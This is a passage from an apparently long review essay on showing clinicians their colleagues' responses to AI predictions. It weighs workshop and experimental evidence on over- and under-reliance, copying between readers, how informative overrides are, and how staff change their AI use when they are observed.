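The administrators were stricter than the sales participants about which comments were worth reading. The mock-up presented the colleagues' cases as similar without saying how, and the administrators wanted earlier decisions about the same device or network address, not just the same type of alert. They valued technical data about the current alert more than any comment, and wanted links to the logs of the earlier incident to check a colleague's account. Soroko and colleagues derive five recommendations from this: give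 comments a standard structure, keep them relevant to the case, link them to past incidents, state the writer's qualifications, and let readers rate them. They add that the qualifications may bias readers.

The nurse's equivalent of the same network address would be the same patient. Knowing what a colleague did the last time this man went home, and how it turned out, could help her more than knowing about 12 other patients with similar blood results.

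### What people in a hospital asked for

The sales and firewall studies showed people a design and asked what they thought of it, which makes favourable answers more likely. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of workshops at Geneva University Hospitals that began without a design. The workshops brought together health professionals, patients, carers, medical students, software developers and other staff, with 20 to 29 people at each session. In the first workshop, participants wrote down what they would regard as signs of transparency, without being given a definition. Almost half had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The most common signs were where the information came from, whether AI was involved, what data it used, and whether a human had reviewed the result.

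In the next workshop, they sorted 26 possible requirements, which the researchers had taken from Swiss and European rules and an index of AI companies' openness. 84% called the ability to request human review of an automated decision essential, the highest share for any requirement. An explanation of the factors that determined the output, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the model's confidence tied for second at 68%.

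This supports the view that people want to know about the humans around a model as well as how the model works. It is weaker evidence for social transparency itself, because someone who asks for human review wants a person to check this decision, and a count of what nurses did for 12 other patients would not satisfy that request. Most participants also wanted to know the determining factors, which contribution charts try to show, so they were not choosing people over explanations.

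Bjelogrlic and colleagues later briefed participants for up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits, then asked again how much transparency they would need before accepting various uses of AI. The answers hardly changed. A short lesson on how SHAP works may therefore do little to reduce the demand for human oversight, though a longer one might have had more effect. The participants were volunteers at one hospital, and they stated preferences without using any system.

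In the last workshop, participants rejected a proposal to note the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan. A hospital that does not record when AI played a part cannot later show nurses how their colleagues responded to it.

### Why responses might complement contributions

Ehsan and colleagues argue that technical explanations cover only half of a system made up of people and software. In their opening scenario, a seller studies a sound explanation of an accurate model's price, offers that price and loses the client. The explanation could not include the client's budget problems because the model had no data on them, but the seller's colleagues might have known. If this is right, feature contributions and other people's responses provide different information, and a user with both will be better informed than a user with only one.

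The argument depends first on contributions being limited to the model's inputs, which is nearly true. Conditional Shapley values can assign a contribution to a feature the model never receives, as they did with body mass index, but only if the analyst has data on that feature. No method can assign a contribution to home care if nobody recorded who received it.

This approach also depends on colleagues supplying facts the model lacks. The interviews make this plausible, since participants readily named such facts from their own work, including clients' allegiances and differences between countries' laws. However, researchers wrote the comments in both mock-ups to be informative. Real nurses at the end of a shift may write "not needed" or nothing at all. Even when the comments show that home care explains four earlier overrides, the nurse still has to find out whether this patient has it.

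If four overrides in 12 have the same cause, adding home care to the model would probably be the better solution. The responses would still have been useful because they revealed a missing feature, and several data scientists in Ehsan and colleagues' study wanted to use comments in this way. But once the model changes, the old comments can mislead nurses. Suppose the new model lowers the man's risk from 38% to 25% because he has home care. A nurse who reads the old comments and lowers it again for the same reason has counted home care twice.

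Other facts will never become features because they are too rare or change too fast. Few training records would describe a patient who is moving to his son's house in another city, and no pricing model trained before 2020 could have learned about the pandemic. Comments are probably most valuable for cases like these.

The remaining claim, that responses show how well a model works in use, is weaker. Acceptance reflects users' opinion of a prediction rather than its accuracy. Outcomes would be more informative, but users' responses affect them. Suppose two of the 12 similar patients were readmitted. If each had a 38% risk, we would expect between four and five readmissions. The model may be overestimating the risk, or the phone calls and home care may have worked. The difference could also be due to chance, since 12 patients with that risk would have two or fewer readmissions about 11% of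 the time. The data team can measure accuracy much better with thousands of records, but once nurses start acting on the predictions, their actions will affect those outcomes too.

Showing other users' responses can hide data errors that feature contributions can reveal. A contribution chart could have exposed the sick woman's mistyped kidney result. A search for similar cases would use the mistyped record, so it would return patients with healthy kidneys, whose low predictions colleagues had rightly accepted. Seeing those responses would make the error look more convincing.

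Conversely, colleagues' responses might help where feature contributions fail. For example, the model has no feature for a patient struggling for breath, but a colleague may have written "breathless on the stairs, phoned anyway" about someone with the same normal results.

Two displays also take longer to read than one. Naiseh observes in *Social eXplainable AI (Social XAI)* that people in healthcare, media and policing already question whether explanations are worth their time. Some participants in Ehsan et al.'s study suggested hiding colleagues' responses until a user asks for them, which would suit a nurse with 30 names on her list.

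### Whether this explains the model at all

One objection, which seems correct, is that colleagues' decisions explain how people use a model and not the model itself. If the hospital secretly replaced its model with a different one that gave the same outputs, the nurses' responses would stay the same, but the feature contributions could change completely. By the standard of faithfulness, a record of overrides does not explain the model at all, because it does not describe how the model works.

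Ehsan and colleagues answer by defining an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question. For a question such as "Why should I accept this price?", the client's budget is part of the answer. They also point out that explanation between people is a social process. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses "social" in a different sense, to mean that one person explains something to another who wants to understand it, and adapts the explanation to what that person already believes. That is a good argument for letting the nurse question the model in a dialogue, though what her colleagues did last month still doesn't explain how the model reached 38%.

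The objection applies much less to showing the ratings behind a recommendation. MovieLens predicts a rating by combining the neighbours' ratings, so the histogram shows what went into the calculation. In jury learning, the software averages the jurors' predicted ratings to reach its verdict. Both displays accurately show part of the calculation, but they don't explain other parts, such as how the software chose the neighbours or predicted each juror's rating.

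It makes sense to accept the objection for colleagues' decisions and limit the claim. The woman who was refused a phone contract could not use the decisions of other companies' staff to check the procedure applied to her data. But the nurse has to decide whom to phone, and a fact about home care may help her more with that than a perfect account of the model.

The reasons colleagues give can also differ from their real ones. A nurse may write "home care" when she actually had no time to call. One security analyst told Ehsan and colleagues, "People are black boxes too, you know." The researchers suggest visibly separating, on the screen, how the AI reached its output from what people made of it.

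## What happens when people see how others responded

The tasks in the pricing and firewall studies had no correct answers, so the studies could not show whether colleagues' responses led to better decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments with a task that does have correct answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw advice from a model that was correct on 15 of the reviews, and some also saw another person's opinion.

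### Opinions shown with every review

To collect the opinions, Lu and colleagues asked 34 other workers to judge the reviews without seeing the model's answers. They chose nine of them as "peers": the three who agreed with the model most often (77% of the time on average), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30%). In the first experiment, 428 participants saw either the model's answer alone or the answer with an opinion from one of these groups.

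The opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. With the high-agreement peers, participants accepted the model's wrong answers less often, by 12 percentage points, but rejected its right answers more often, by 6.1 points. Their accuracy did not change significantly. Because the model was right three times out of four, these figures imply a change in accuracy of 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1, or about −1.6 points. If people reacted the same way to other models, the opinions would help only with a model that was right less than about 66% of the time, and few hospitals would buy a model that inaccurate.

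Participants followed the model less when a peer disagreed with it, whether or not the model was right, but a peer's agreement did not make them follow it more. The agreement rates imply that the high-agreement peers judged about 72% of the reviews correctly, the middle group 52% and the low-agreement peers 42%, compared with the model's 75%. More accurate peers might have helped participants more.

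In their second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues reused the earlier opinions but told some people that they came from another AI model. Whether people thought the opinions came from a person or a machine made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw opinions. Each opinion was only "positive" or "negative", though, without the reasons that the sellers in the pricing study had valued.

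Participants spent only about five to eight seconds on each review, although the reviews were nearly 300 words long, so they can hardly have read them. They would have had little information beyond the two answers, whereas a nurse who has met the patient knows much more. The findings may therefore apply better to hurried data labelling than to decisions on a ward.

### Opinions on request

In the third experiment, 336 participants worked on the same reviews, and those in two of the three groups could press a button to see a peer's opinion. Across all participants, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

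Only about a third of the people who had a button for requesting a peer's opinion ever pressed it. Lu and colleagues matched the 31 who asked for a high-agreement peer's opinion at least once with similar people who had no button. Those who asked accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but that difference could be due to chance. The 44 who asked for a low-agreement peer's opinion also accepted fewer wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones.

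This result is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small, self-selected group. The matching covered characteristics such as age, education and programming knowledge, but people who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure. They also weren't very good at knowing when to ask, as those in the high-agreement group requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the model got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

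### How strongly an override suggests an error

The peers in these experiments never saw the model's answers, whereas a hospital's log would record what nurses did after seeing them. To work out how strongly an override suggests that an answer is wrong, suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers, 20% of which are wrong, and users override 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, a user would on average override 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. An overridden answer would therefore have a 6 in 14 chance of being wrong, or about 43%, compared with 20% for all answers.

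If *k* users override the same answer independently, the odds that it is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{k}$$

Each independent override triples the odds of error. After five, the odds are about 61 to 1, or a 98% chance of error. But if four of the five users copied the first, their overrides add no information, and the chance is still 43%, the same as after one override. A display would show "5 colleagues overrode this" in both cases.

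Acceptances are weaker evidence, because users accept most answers anyway. With the same figures, one acceptance lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 16%, and five independent ones lower it to about 7%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone responded to the same answer. In the example of the 71-year-old man, nurses had overridden the predictions for five of 12 similar patients. Each override was a response to a different prediction and is mainly evidence about the patient it concerned, so the nurse cannot multiply the odds in this way.

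### Independent opinions compared with responses

Real users don't usually make independent errors, even when they cannot see each other. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, made by people including dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and laypeople judging news headlines and online reviews. The table applies the override calculation to Berger and colleagues' reported averages and to the film-review peers. In both cases, people judged without seeing the model's answer.

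| Who disagreed with the model | Chance of error beforehand | After one disagreement | After a second person also disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the invented example | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| High-agreement film-review peers | 25% | 43% | Unknown |
| Middle-group peers | 25% | 27% | Unknown |
| Low-agreement peers | 25% | 26% | Unknown |
| People in the ten datasets | 23% | 38% | 50% |

Disagreement from the middle and low-agreement peers was almost useless as a warning, because they disagreed with the model nearly as often when it was right as when it was wrong. In the ten datasets, when two people disagreed with the AI without seeing each other's answers, they were right only about half the time. Some cases mislead most people, so a second person often repeats the first one's mistake. In the invented example, where errors are independent, two overrides would raise the chance that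 the model was wrong to 69%.

Berger and colleagues' figures also allow a rough comparison between independent opinions and responses to advice. People who disagreed with the AI at first and then saw its answer kept their own in 66% of the cases where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong. If nobody who agreed at first later changed their mind, the AI was wrong in 43% of the cases where people overrode its advice, compared with 38% of those where they disagreed before seeing it. The AI was wrong in 17% of the cases where people accepted its advice, compared with 15% of those where they agreed before seeing it.

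So the two kinds of evidence can be fairly similar, at least when people form an opinion before they see the AI's output. A nurse who sees the 38% first may never form her own opinion. Her acceptance could mean that she agrees, or that she had no view and went along with the model.

### Copying among professionals

The best evidence on copying among professionals comes from breast screening without AI. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared these arrangements using data on 1.1 million women.

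When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want to recall her, seeing the decision made no difference. Copying matters here because most centres refer a case to a third reader or group only if the first two readers disagree.

Where second readers could not see the first reader's decision, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% where they could, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ. But the centres may have differed in other ways, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. Even if copying explains the whole five-point effect, these readers usually judged for themselves, and were far from the extreme case in which everyone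 copies the first override.

In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a chest X-ray tool, one doctor described a "herd effect" and expected to use the tool less if many colleagues didn't use it. Others objected that wide acceptance does not relieve a doctor of responsibility for the decision. *Would I regret being different?* cites a 2018 finding that seeing other people use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was did.

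Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated how copying could affect a group of 400 AI users. Each user could solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The tasks were hard and the AI was poor. As Biswas increased how strongly users were influenced by seeing others accept answers unchecked, the share of tasks on which they checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. Making colleagues' checking visible reversed this, and nearly everyone checked. Making checking easier, without changing what users saw of each other, raised it only from 4% to 12%.

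The simulation shows how a small tendency to copy could spread, but Biswas assumed that tendency instead of measuring it. Biswas also made visible checking more than three times as influential as visible unchecked use, and with a weaker setting the recovery was only partial. It would take an experiment to find out whether seeing "3 colleagues checked the record" would influence a nurse that strongly.

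A second simulation, in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025), tests how copying affects a group's knowledge. Its 1,000 learners try to find the best behaviour in a slowly changing world. They can investigate for themselves, which carries a penalty, or copy another learner or an AI without one. Copying spreads because it avoids the penalty, but fewer learners then discover what has changed. The group eventually does no better than if copying were impossible. A log of responses could become outdated in the same way, as nurses who copy earlier entries add new ones that look like fresh judgements.

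### What a log of overrides leaves out

Even without copying, a log may not show which overrides were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists in a US hospital system where an AI tool checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Only 3.8% of the patients whose scans the AI had checked had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist may have been wrong at first, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who need a second scan are also unlikely to be typical.

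Some of the radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The number of overrides could therefore reflect one sceptical radiologist who reads many scans. As a group, the radiologists rejected 30% of flagged clots in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the tool was good or become complacent, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which.

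People can also give the same response after very different amounts of thought. Radiologists who moved the mouse over about a quarter of the AI's alerts agreed with 91% of its positive findings. Agreement was 81% both for those who moved the mouse over 8% of alerts and for those who did so for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was examining its findings closely. A display that showed only "overrode" would not distinguish between these two groups.

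*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that an override is highly informative because the clinician has weighed the recommendation against knowledge of the patient and chosen something else. But it also cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, and at the top of that range they are probably dismissing many alerts without considering them. If clinicians overrode 98% of wrong alerts and 95% of right ones, an override would raise the probability that an alert was wrong from 20% to only about 20.5%.

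### When staff know that others can see

Recording responses may also change them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get further work at double the pay. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched.

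| | AI use hidden from the evaluator | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task, again with AI help, so they had good reason to take good advice. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong records, and telling the workers so, made no difference.

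Their worry was realistic. When Almog rehired some workers to rate others, they marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians rated a fictional doctor's skill out of 7. The average was 5.93 for a doctor who used no generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to check a decision, and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool.

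People react to being observed even when nothing depends on the observer's opinion. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy and luck. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with the average. In this group, use of the AI's answers was 4.5 percentage points lower and accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

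Neither experiment involved professionals or a display that colleagues could see. On a ward where managers had promoted the model, nurses might instead accept more of its outputs for fear of being seen to override it. In either case, the log would become less informative. If being watched led users in the invented example to override 15% of right answers instead of 10%, while they still overrode 30% of wrong ones, a single override would imply a 33% chance that the model was wrong instead of 43%.

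### Asking for a judgement first

The best-supported safeguard is to collect each person's judgement before showing them anyone else's. Besides the mammography comparison, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that second readers who worked blind found 82 cancers the first readers had missed in 99,013 mammograms. They recalled 612 more women to find these cancers, so most of the extra recalls were false alarms.

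Berger and colleagues extend this idea with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers used people's existing answers to calculate how accurate this procedure would have been. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and tied in two. The three it lost all came from a task where people alone did little better than guessing.

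The procedure does better because people who have already formed an opinion are reluctant to change it. They adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71%. But the second person also rejected the AI's wrong answers less often, in 47% of such cases compared with 80% for people who received the advice themselves. The gain therefore depends on the AI being right most of the time. A second person is also expensive, and the procedure needed one in 22% to 49% of cases.

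Nobody in this procedure sees anyone else's response. For a yes-or-no decision, a hospital may therefore get more from its staff's judgements by combining them than by showing them to colleagues. But the nurse would not learn from a vote that four earlier patients had home care. For that, she needs to see her colleagues' reasons, preferably after recording her own decision. The software would have to enforce this order, since *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let second readers choose to see the first reader's decision.

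### Reasons, outcomes and requests

Lu and colleagues suggest also showing the reasons behind an opinion, so that people think about a disagreement instead of just noticing it. They did not test this, and reasons can also make bad answers more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas, most of them after hearing answers that went against common moral norms. A supposed AI influenced them more when it justified its answers in a sentence or two, and it then had about as much influence as a unanimous group of people on a video call.

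Reasons the nurse can check seem safer. If the reason is "home care starts tomorrow", she can look up whether that is true of her own patient. If it is "seemed well", she has nothing to check and may simply agree. Adding outcomes would help her see which overrides had worked out, but as the embolism scans show, outcomes will often be missing. The display should then say "outcome unknown", because an override with no bad outcome on record can otherwise look like a success. It could also give the number of people behind a count, so that six overrides by one nurse don't look like six people's opinions.

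The film-review experiment gives some support for showing other people's responses only on request. But the people who never ask may be the ones who most need a second opinion. Lu and colleagues propose that a system could instead offer one when the model's confidence is low. This would miss cases where the model is confident and wrong.

### Protecting staff and patients

Almog's experiments give some indirect support for hiding identities, since people made better use of the AI when the observer could not see how much they relied on it. The administrators in the firewall study wanted to know whether a comment came from someone qualified, and a job title would often be enough to show that.

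Staff on a small ward can be identifiable even without their names. If only two discharge nurses worked last Tuesday, the role and date nearly identify the one who overrode the model. The hospital could show the month instead of the day, and hide entries until several people have contributed. Comments can identify patients as well. A colleague may recognise a man from a note that he is moving in with his son in another city, so the software should show a short category such as "care moving elsewhere" unless the nurse has a reason to open the full record.

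The hospital may still need names for audits and investigating mistakes. It could keep them in a separate record with restricted access and tell staff who can open it and why. If it also used that record to rank nurses by how often they override the model, it would recreate the conditions of Almog's experiment, in which workers gave up accuracy to look less dependent on the AI.
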